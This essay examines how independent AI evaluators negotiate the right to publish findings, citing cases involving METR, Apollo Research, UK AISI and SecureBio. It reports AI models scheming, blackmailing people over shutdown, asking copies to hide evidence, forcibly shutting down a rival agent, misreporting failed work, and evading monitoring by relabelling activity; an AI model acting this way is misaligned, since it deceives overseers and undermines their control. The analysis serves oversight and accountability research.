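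Some details would be dangerous to publish. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the method automatically. OpenAI describes this result publicly but leaves out the method, so readers learned that the safeguards had failed without attackers getting instructions. A short delay in publication is also sensible if a developer needs time to fix such a flaw.

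Developers can correct errors that outsiders could not find. METR had no obvious way to know about the bug in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint until OpenAI warned it. Without the warning, METR might have published results from a faulty version, and a frightening or reassuring number can spread widely before anyone corrects it.

The best argument for review is that it gets evaluators more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought, internal benchmark scores and information about incidents inside the company. Few companies would give such material to someone who could publish it the next day. METR needed nobody's permission for its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which the companies had no part in, but it also had no company to ask about training or internal incidents. METR argues that informal arrangements let people try this kind of evaluation without the friction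 of a formal oversight relationship. If METR had insisted on an unconditional right to publish from the start, it might well have been given much less information.

### When the confidential fact is the evidence

Most of these arguments justify something weaker than a right to approve the text. To correct an error, the developer needs to see the draft and comment on it, but the evaluator can still decide what to do with the comments. To protect a trade secret or a jailbreak, the developer needs to be able to remove it from the draft, and perhaps to delay publication for a fixed time. The argument from access could justify an approval right, because it justifies whatever terms the developer insists on before sharing anything.

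Developers may also have worse reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could benefit from hiding which version of a model it submits for testing, because it could then give its customers a different one. It might also keep its training data private to avoid copyright claims. When a developer marks a passage in an evaluator's draft as confidential, the evaluator may not be able to tell which kind of reason the developer has.

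The hardest cases are those where the evaluator's conclusion depends on secret information. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do by April 2026. It extended the trend in time horizons forward from this model's, moving the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

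METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Confidential information from OpenAI then made METR more confident, and it concluded that the 20-hour bound was justified. In its table of assurances, METR writes only that OpenAI shared confidential information about this assumption, so readers can't check what confirmed the projection, though they can follow its other steps.

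The confidential information was reassuring in this case. Suppose instead that OpenAI had told METR that it had been using such models for six months. That would have added about 120 days of growth to the projection. On the faster of METR's two trends, where the time horizon doubles every four months, the worst case would have risen to roughly 27 hours, well past the bound. METR would then have had an important reason to withdraw its reassurance, and by METR's own account of the terms, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion.

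Findings of this sort also tend to be ones nobody else can supply. Once a model is on sale, other researchers can measure its time horizon, so a developer gains little by suppressing that number. But those researchers cannot find out what the model did inside the company or how the developer trained it. OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR mention the incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But if METR is right that only deep access to internal systems can show whether future models have learned to evade detection, a growing share of the most important conclusions will depend on information that developers can keep confidential.

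A redaction right would be a considerable improvement, because METR could at least publish its conclusion without the fact behind it. But a conclusion can give the fact away. If METR had announced that something OpenAI told it had undermined the 20-hour bound, competitors could have guessed that OpenAI was further ahead than it seemed. In its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff to base their comments about AI companies only on public information, and warns that even confirming what METR has no access to can reveal something by exclusion. A developer could therefore argue in good faith that the conclusion itself was confidential.

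## What protects an evaluator's freedom to report bad news?

If a developer has the right to approve what an evaluator publishes, it can keep a finding from the public by not answering. Some evaluators have tried to prevent this by settling better terms before either side knows whether the news will be good. One attempt is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's public launch, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that the standard covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and that METR's staff contributed to it.

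SecureBio also helped write AEF-1. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* picks out examples from the standard, explains how SecureBio meets them and adds SecureBio's own practices, so some of the detail may not be required of every forum member. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a company, but most of its ideas about publication would suit ordinary pre-release tests equally well.

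### Control of the method and the write-up

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. In its open letter of September 2026, the forum asks for the same editorial control for evaluators inside companies.

SecureBio can't choose its access in the same way, because only the developer can supply an unreleased model. It tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. SecureBio discloses which versions it had for each test and reports when it thinks its access was too limited to assess a risk properly. A developer that refused to provide the unfiltered version therefore couldn't safely present SecureBio's results as a full assessment.

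SecureBio also tries to stop developers from preparing a model for the test. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks a developer could have seen may have learned the answers rather than the skill. SecureBio marks its evaluations with canary strings, distinctive bits of text that make a leaked task easier to find. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they can't tell which tasks to work on, and it forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test and score well without making the model much safer.

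### A separate report, and time to comment on it

SecureBio controls the write-up in its own reports but claims no control over the passage about its work in a developer's system card. To keep its findings in context, it publishes a report or a shorter statement alongside the company's document, as it did for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its commitment to publish covers only results that are appropriate to make public. That limit is sensible in biology, where a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but it also means readers can't infer much from the absence of a report.

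The usefulness of a separate report depends on how much it may contain. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure:

- nothing, not even that the assessment took place;
- a statement that it took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates;
- a summary of the findings, access, limitations and recommendations;
- a detailed report that adds the methods, the evidence and any constraints the contract placed on the evaluator.

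Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security, because people may take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. The developer and evaluator may disagree about what belongs in a summary. A developer could press the evaluator to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter.

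Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a limited time before publication to point out factual mistakes and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps control of the text. If the developer does nothing, the report still comes out on the planned date.

Neither Charnock and colleagues nor SecureBio, which also sends developers its reports in advance, specifies a number of days for comment. Any fixed period is awkward for tests before a launch, since even a week would have delayed METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A fixed period therefore helps readers most when the developer also provides the model early enough for the evaluator to finish before the launch.

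### Redactions that cannot hide a finding

Under a narrow redaction right, the developer may remove only listed kinds of information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a list for evaluators inside companies: security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive information, and third parties' confidential information. Charnock and colleagues liken this list to their own limits. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio likewise lets developers identify confidential business information, but gives them no authority to redact its results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

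A finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. If a model lies about its work, customers will care, so a developer could object to the finding as commercially sensitive when its real concern is embarrassment. Under SecureBio's wording, whether a cut is allowed depends on its purpose. But an evaluator can rarely prove a developer's purpose, and SecureBio doesn't specify who decides when the two sides disagree. The contract would probably be safer if it let the developer remove supporting detail but required it to leave the finding in some form.

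SecureBio can appeal to sources outside its relationship with the AI company when deciding which biological information is too dangerous to release. It withholds material that falls within the BioTIER refusal set, a list of categories, or that it judges hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It names no comparable reference for trade secrets, so disputes about those are between SecureBio and the company.

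An evaluator can say in a redaction statement whether the remaining cuts materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio does this, METR and Redwood Research did it in their report on the Hugging Face attack, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it for all evaluators. The statement protects readers only if the evaluator is free to write an unfavourable one, so the contract should also bar the developer from redacting it.

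### Pay and the right to leave

SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results. It asks some companies to cover testing costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses in every public report whether it received funding. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies provide access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. An evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on the result loses no money under its current contract by reporting bad news, though it may still worry about getting the next contract.

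An evaluator might also want the right to end the engagement and announce that it has done so, perhaps without giving the reason. It could use this right if a developer withdrew access halfway through a test or refused to let it publish a serious finding. Readers of the system card would then know that something had gone wrong, and the developer would have an incentive to settle the dispute. But readers might imagine something far worse than the truth, and an evaluator could threaten to leave over a minor point.

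The published terms give evaluators little protection for reporting bad news. SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation, but only where there is too little protection against harmful use of its testing. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the engagement became public. They think this might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but acknowledge that it would let a company keep adverse findings from the public. They leave the clause out of their recommendations and argue for guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

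Charnock and colleagues also propose a legal safe harbour, a contractual promise that the developer will not take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It would cover findings the evaluator reports through the agreed process. This could help an evaluator that would otherwise soften a conclusion for fear of a lawsuit, even one it would probably win. It would not obviously protect an evaluator that left and went straight to a newspaper. A right to leave and announce the departure would therefore need its own clause, with a statement agreed in advance by both sides.

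### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR tried several of these terms together in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also answered a detailed questionnaire about the models' capabilities and how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. After the private reports, each company had approval over the release of its own non-public information, but not over the public report itself.

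METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was a notice, not a request for approval. It still made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The report opens with a redaction statement covering all four companies. According to METR, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except for redactions the report points out.

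In the report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected this to change substantially in the following months.

METR also published an embarrassing detail about Anthropic, which Charnock and colleagues recount. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, which let the agent avoid the monitoring entirely. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information about itself but evidently allowed METR to publish this.

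In an announcement that appears in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that the companies "had no editorial control". That fairly describes who wrote the conclusions, but the companies still had considerable power over the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, whether or not it was a trade secret. This right is much wider than the one SecureBio describes.

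METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention these individually.

The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved any non-public information for the report. METR prepared the private reports before that step, so a company could apparently have learned what METR thought of it and then withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. There is no evidence that any company did this, but readers can't assume that the four companies in the report were the only ones that began the process.

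METR also held back in ways its agreements did not require. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but the lack of comparisons is a more serious loss for customers and regulators, who would like to know which company has the weakest monitoring.

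METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and argues that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Even so, the terms were clearly better than those of its earlier evaluations, in which OpenAI had to approve the text. The pilot also avoided the rush before a launch, because it assessed companies rather than a particular new model. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and now lists a second one for August to October 2026.

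### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives an unreleased model 40 long programming tasks, and the model completes 20. In 8 of the 20 failures it tells the user the work is unfinished, and in the other 12 it reports success. The developer has let the evaluator read the model's private reasoning traces, and in all 12 cases they include a statement that the code fails the tests and a plan to present it as finished. The evaluator concludes that the model hid its failure in 12 of the 40 tasks.

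| Terms | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| Approval right, and the developer objects to the finding | "The model completed 20 of 40 long tasks. Its closing summaries were sometimes incomplete." |
| Narrow redaction right with a redaction statement | "In 12 of 40 tasks, the model's private reasoning shows that it knew it had failed, but it told the user it had succeeded. The developer removed our extracts from this reasoning. It removed nothing else important to our conclusions." |
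| Public access only, after release | "In 12 of 40 tasks, the released model reported success although its code failed our tests. We could not see its private reasoning, so we do not know whether it was aware of the failure." |

Under the approval right, the developer could also have approved the original finding unchanged or blocked the whole report. The softened version is perhaps the most likely result of a negotiation, because it contains nothing false and the evaluator may prefer it to publishing nothing. But readers would think the model was a little careless in its summaries and would have no reason to suspect that it had knowingly misled its users.

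Under the narrow redaction right, readers get the number and its meaning, though they have to trust the evaluator's interpretation of reasoning they can't see. A developer might argue that the figure of 12 is confidential because it comes from confidential traces. If the developer won that argument, the evaluator could still write that the model sometimes concealed failures and that the developer had removed a figure material to this conclusion. Readers would know about the problem but not how common it was. If the developer could also remove the conclusion, readers would learn only that something important was missing.

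An evaluator that uses only public access, as METR did for DeepSeek and Qwen models, doesn't need anyone's approval, and other researchers can repeat its test. But in the example, the evaluator must wait until the model is on sale, and the released version might not behave exactly like the earlier checkpoint. The table uses the same count for both versions only to keep the comparison simple.

Without the private traces, the evaluator also can't tell whether the model lied about its code working or made a mistake. This distinction is the most important part of the finding. Better testing might fix a mistake, but if the model lied, its other statements about its own work may be unreliable too, including those it makes in safety tests. An evaluator that had already read the traces under an NDA could rerun the tasks on the public model, but it would have to publish the weaker result while knowing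 the stronger one.

### When the evaluator is wrong

These safeguards would also protect an evaluator whose bad news is false. Evaluators often work quickly, using new tests that are hard to score, and an alarming result can bring them more attention than a dull one. A developer with no power over the text might be unable to stop a false claim from spreading during launch week. Even careful evaluators make large corrections, as METR did when it roughly halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon.

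The invented finding could be wrong in several ways. For example, the developer might show that in 3 of the 12 cases, a fault in the evaluator's software hid the final test results from the model. The model's remarks about failing tests would then refer to an earlier attempt, and it might have believed it had fixed the code. That would reduce the count to 9 of 40.

Forty tasks is also a small sample. Even if all 12 cases were correct and the tasks were typical of the model's work, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 18% to 45%. The evaluator could also exaggerate without saying anything false. "The model hid 60% of its failures" sounds twice as bad as "the model hid a failure in 30% of tasks", but both describe the same 12 cases.

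A comment period lets the developer point out the software fault before publication. SecureBio publishes errata for errors that survive, and when it changes its opinion. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's case on automated research, it promised a further update if changes in the public version of Anthropic's report materially affected METR's opinions. But a correction usually reaches fewer people than the original claim, so evaluators need to be careful with the first version, especially the sentence journalists are likely to quote.

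Published methods help outsiders find mistakes that both the evaluator and the developer have missed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators default to maximum transparency, disclosing enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. SecureBio discloses which evaluations it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the results. But it keeps some tasks private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it much harder for others to repeat those evaluations independently. SecureBio plans to disclose which evaluations are private and which are public, so readers will know which results they could check.

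A developer that still disagrees can publish a reply. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers state which of the evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, give a timetable and explain why they reject the others. Unresolved disagreements could appear alongside the findings. In the example, the developer could publish its argument about the three disputed cases and the evaluator could answer it. This is better for readers than a veto because they can see what the dispute is about.

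The exchange is fair only if both sides can use the evidence. The developer can quote the private traces, but the NDA may prevent the evaluator from quoting the lines that support its own reading. A contract could fix this by letting the evaluator disclose any trace the developer relies on in its reply, with enough surrounding text to show what the quoted lines meant.

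## When have evaluators stated a warning or withheld reassurance, and what followed?

Evaluators have sometimes got warnings and doubts published, even under contracts that gave them few rights. Since May 2025, they have advised a company against deploying a version of its model, declined to give a verdict, reported that they could not check a company's safeguards, and disputed a company's account of its own risks. No developer cancelled a release in these cases, but some changed the model, the safeguards or their published text.

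The cautions make different claims:

- a stated danger, where the evaluator found a serious problem in the model or its safeguards;
- an inconclusive result, where the tests ran but support no firm conclusion, as with METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol;
- a limit of access, where the evaluator could not run the test that mattered;
- a refusal to conclude, where the evaluator gives no overall judgement at all.

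Only a stated danger counts directly against the model. The other cautions mean that readers know less than they might think, but a developer can easily present them as good news because the evaluator has not reported a danger.

### Advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, either to customers or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic reported the findings and the advice in the system card it published when it released the model on 22 May 2025.

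To its credit, Anthropic published this advice in its own document. It wrote that its own tests had found similar behaviour in early versions. It blamed this largely on the model's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, a customer's standing instructions to the model, and said that later training had mostly fixed the problem. It then released a later version, so it didn't directly overrule Apollo.

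There is a good case that the process worked as it should. Developers give evaluators early checkpoints so that there is time to fix what they find, and an alarming result at that stage is not in itself a failure. But the card gives Apollo's findings only for the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of the fix to judge whether the released model still schemed at a high rate.

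*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's overall verdict on the released model: "we find concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions". The examples include attempts to blackmail people who the model believed were trying to shut it down. Anthropic decided that such behaviour did not amount to a major new risk, but it released the model with extra protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Newman and colleagues present these as a response to the concerning findings in general. However, the protections they mention, against universal jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights, make it harder for people to misuse or steal the model and would do little about a model that deceives its own developer.

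The released model got some outside scrutiny in October 2025, five months after its launch, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR summarized the report as arguing that the risk from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but "not negligible". METR assessed Anthropic's argument but did not repeat Apollo's tests.

### No verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo also tested early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but this time it gave no formal assessment. According to the system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no obvious case of serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that the testing was therefore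 not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

An experiment on an older model shows that Apollo had reason to be so cautious. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. By the first pair of figures, an evaluator who left the remarks in would have seen only a little over half of the covert behaviour.

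These figures apply to o3, so nobody can use them to correct a result for Opus 4.6. Counting the remarks can also miss awareness that a model doesn't voice. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of a later model, Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced awareness in 0.8%.

Anthropic investigated the problem that had kept Apollo Research from reaching a verdict on Opus 4.6 by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being in a test. With those patterns suppressed, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. Apollo now argues that when a developer uses such a tool in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent access. Lack of access was probably part of the reason Apollo declined to reach a verdict. It might have reached one with the tool, though it would still have needed time.

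Readers still benefited from learning that Apollo had reached no verdict. Apollo could truthfully have reported only that it had seen no obvious case of serious misalignment, which many readers would have taken as a pass. Anthropic could also have left Apollo out of the card, since there was no result to report.

Anthropic's own tests were also becoming less informative. According to Transformer's *Going in blind*, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all the company's cyber tests, so they could no longer track further progress. It had also roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could rule out the next level of risk from autonomous AI research. Anthropic then surveyed 16 employees and decided that the model probably could not yet fully automate a junior researcher's work, though it admitted some uncertainty.

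OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within the same hour. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" threshold for cyber risk, but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as if it did, which meant stronger precautions. Apollo's missing verdict on Opus 4.6 had no comparable effect, and Anthropic released the model anyway. A developer could commit in advance to treating an outside evaluator's refusal to conclude as it would treat its own failure to rule out a danger. Evaluators' doubts would then have more practical effect, but developers might be tempted to avoid evaluators who are likely to have them.

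### GPT-5.5 and the fix that UK AISI could not check

UK AISI warned of a weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and reported that it lacked the access to test OpenAI's fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had addressed the issue, but UK AISI was unable "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

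OpenAI replied that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. This evidence has some value, but it is limited because a safeguard can block every jailbreak that testers have already verified and still fail against a new one. UK AISI had already shown that it could find a new one in a working day, so the most informative test would have been to let the same experts try again on the final version.

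The safeguards mattered because the model was so capable. UK AISI considered GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. SecureBio found that it could help with practical problems in virology laboratories better than experts could. OpenAI still released a version to the general public. It relied on the model to refuse dangerous cyber requests from ordinary users, and allowed such requests only from people it had vetted.

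Anthropic made a different decision about Mythos, whose cyber abilities were similar or slightly better. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in the thezvi newsletter's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work. He thinks the company probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by waiting. The two developers' opposite choices about public access show that an evaluator's measurement of a model's capabilities does not determine whether the developer will release it.

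Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concludes from the GPT-5.5 case that no developer should decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. He is not calling GPT-5.5 dangerous. The updated safeguards may have been robust, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. He objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. That seems fair, although readers knew there was a gap only because UK AISI specified which configuration it had not verified. A statement that UK AISI had tested the safeguards, with no further detail, would also have been true but far more reassuring.

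### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, examining whether the evidence supports Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models is low. The reviews usually appear after the models are in use, so they are unlikely to change a release, but they can change what Anthropic says about it.

In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR drew on the system card, outside research, its own measurements and non-public evidence from Anthropic. It reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a revised one dated 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. The most visible result was therefore a change to Anthropic's text, about a month after the model came out.

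METR was more critical in May, when it found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR withheld reassurance without claiming the risk was high, so Anthropic's conclusion could still be right. METR reached the same verdict in an updated review that took Anthropic's planned changes into account.

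Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used internally, known as Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The evidence came from controlled tests designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival. It also sometimes misled people about the quality of its work.

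METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In that section, Anthropic (*Risk Report*, 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The reviewers questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary.

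Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and these terms were among the worst that METR has disclosed. Anthropic does not seem to have used these powers. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

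### A disputed threshold

In its November review of the risks of automated AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development. The threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

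METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had spent about eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

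METR had evidence that the public lacked, and it measurably changed the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 times with the index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses. METR attributed its higher figure to including models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. But a card that relies on released models can easily lag behind developments inside the company.

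METR acknowledged that its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more kinds of research. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave very little weight to this figure, the most dramatic it received, because the employees put little effort into their answers and a person who works faster does not necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

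Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, fearing that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so. Readers therefore know that METR disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold, but they can't fully check which is right. KSL adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration.

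Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This argument is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because if METR is right that AI-driven acceleration is dangerous, instructions for producing it are dangerous too. But it also means that the public may learn less about the cause of a speed-up when that cause is more alarming.

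Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review but redacted nothing from it, whereas it redacted a great deal from the November publications. The obvious explanation is that METR had seen far more in November. The October reviewers also broadly agreed with the company, while the later ones disputed an important claim. That may have mattered too, but McCandlish's explanation is enough to account for the difference. A developer's restraint with one report is weak evidence of how it will treat the next one.

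Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further than the review. She wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The two statements do not conflict, because she was judging the situation in November and the review covered the models of 15 July.

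METR published its view of the 15 July models almost four months after that date, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The review came too late to be an early warning about the models it covered, though it could still influence how Anthropic handles the next ones. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy along with new safety and security measures. He did not say in his statement that Anthropic would slow down or hold back a model because of METR's findings.

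### Cards that name no evaluator

Readers can weigh these cautions because they know who gave them. Much less is public about some other developers. In METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, the 2026 entries mention only two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI appear only in a 2025 entry about companies' published safety policies. METR's Frontier Risk Report did cover Google and Meta, but such a report does not replace a finding about a particular model in that model's card.

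If a card names no evaluator, the company may have asked no outsider to test the model. Or an outsider may have tested it and found nothing the company thought worth printing, or something the company preferred to leave out. The evaluator may also have asked not to appear, perhaps so that readers wouldn't mistake a brief test for an endorsement. Apollo Research says it has worked with all frontier AI labs on their tests before release, so a card that doesn't mention Apollo is weak evidence that Apollo never saw the model.

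Some developers mention an evaluator without naming it, which is a little better than silence but removes most of the value of a caution. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 was informative because Apollo is known for testing whether models scheme. If Anthropic had written that "an external partner" gave no formal assessment, readers could not have told whether a leading specialist had found the problem too hard or a small contractor had run out of time, or known where to look for a fuller report.

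Developers can be candid about risks without outside help. In the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that the model had passed its early warning alert threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues cite this as evidence that models were approaching dangerous levels. But if only the developer judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, the public finds out only when the developer thinks it has and says so. For Anthropic's threshold for AI research, METR could tell the public that the company might have missed a crossing.

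### What a handful of published warnings can tell us

The developers' responses depended a good deal on what kind of caution they received.

| Case | Kind of caution | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint | Stated danger, with advice against deployment | Trained the model further and released a later version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Refusal to conclude | Released the model and published the evaluator's reasons |
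| GPT-5.5 safeguards | Stated danger, then a limit of access | Updated the safeguards and released the model without UK AISI's check |
| Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research | Reassurance withheld because the argument was inadequate | Planned changes to the report |
| Anthropic's August 2026 case on automated research | Disagreement about an early warning threshold | Promised its own analysis and new safety measures |

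Developers could repair a specific fault found before release, but doubts and criticisms of an argument mostly led to more writing. Warnings about what remains unknown have had the least effect on what companies release, because they gave developers no specific fault to fix. Even the repairs may not have depended on the evaluators. Anthropic said it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early Opus 4 versions, so it might have retrained the model without Apollo's advice.

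None of these evaluators publicly said that a released model was too dangerous to sell. Apollo's advice was about a version Anthropic did not release, UK AISI's jailbreak worked on safeguards OpenAI then changed, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. The public record fits two explanations. Developers may fix the serious problems before launch, as they say they do. Or a warning may be much easier to publish once the developer can add that it has dealt with the problem, and other warnings may stay private.

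The cases show that developers will sometimes allow the publication of findings that embarrass them. METR published its claim that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration in the same month that the company planned to go public, when a company determined to suppress bad news would have had an obvious motive to block it. But the case is little evidence of what happens when the developer holds a veto, because the right METR described for the November review was only a right to redact.

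Readers cannot learn from these cases how often evaluators' warnings go unpublished. To start finding out, they would need a list of every outside evaluator that was given access to a model, including those that gave no verdict or whose findings the developer left out of the card. Developers could add this list to each card without revealing technical secrets, though they might have to renegotiate contracts that keep the engagement confidential.

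## What may evaluators publish when they work inside the company?

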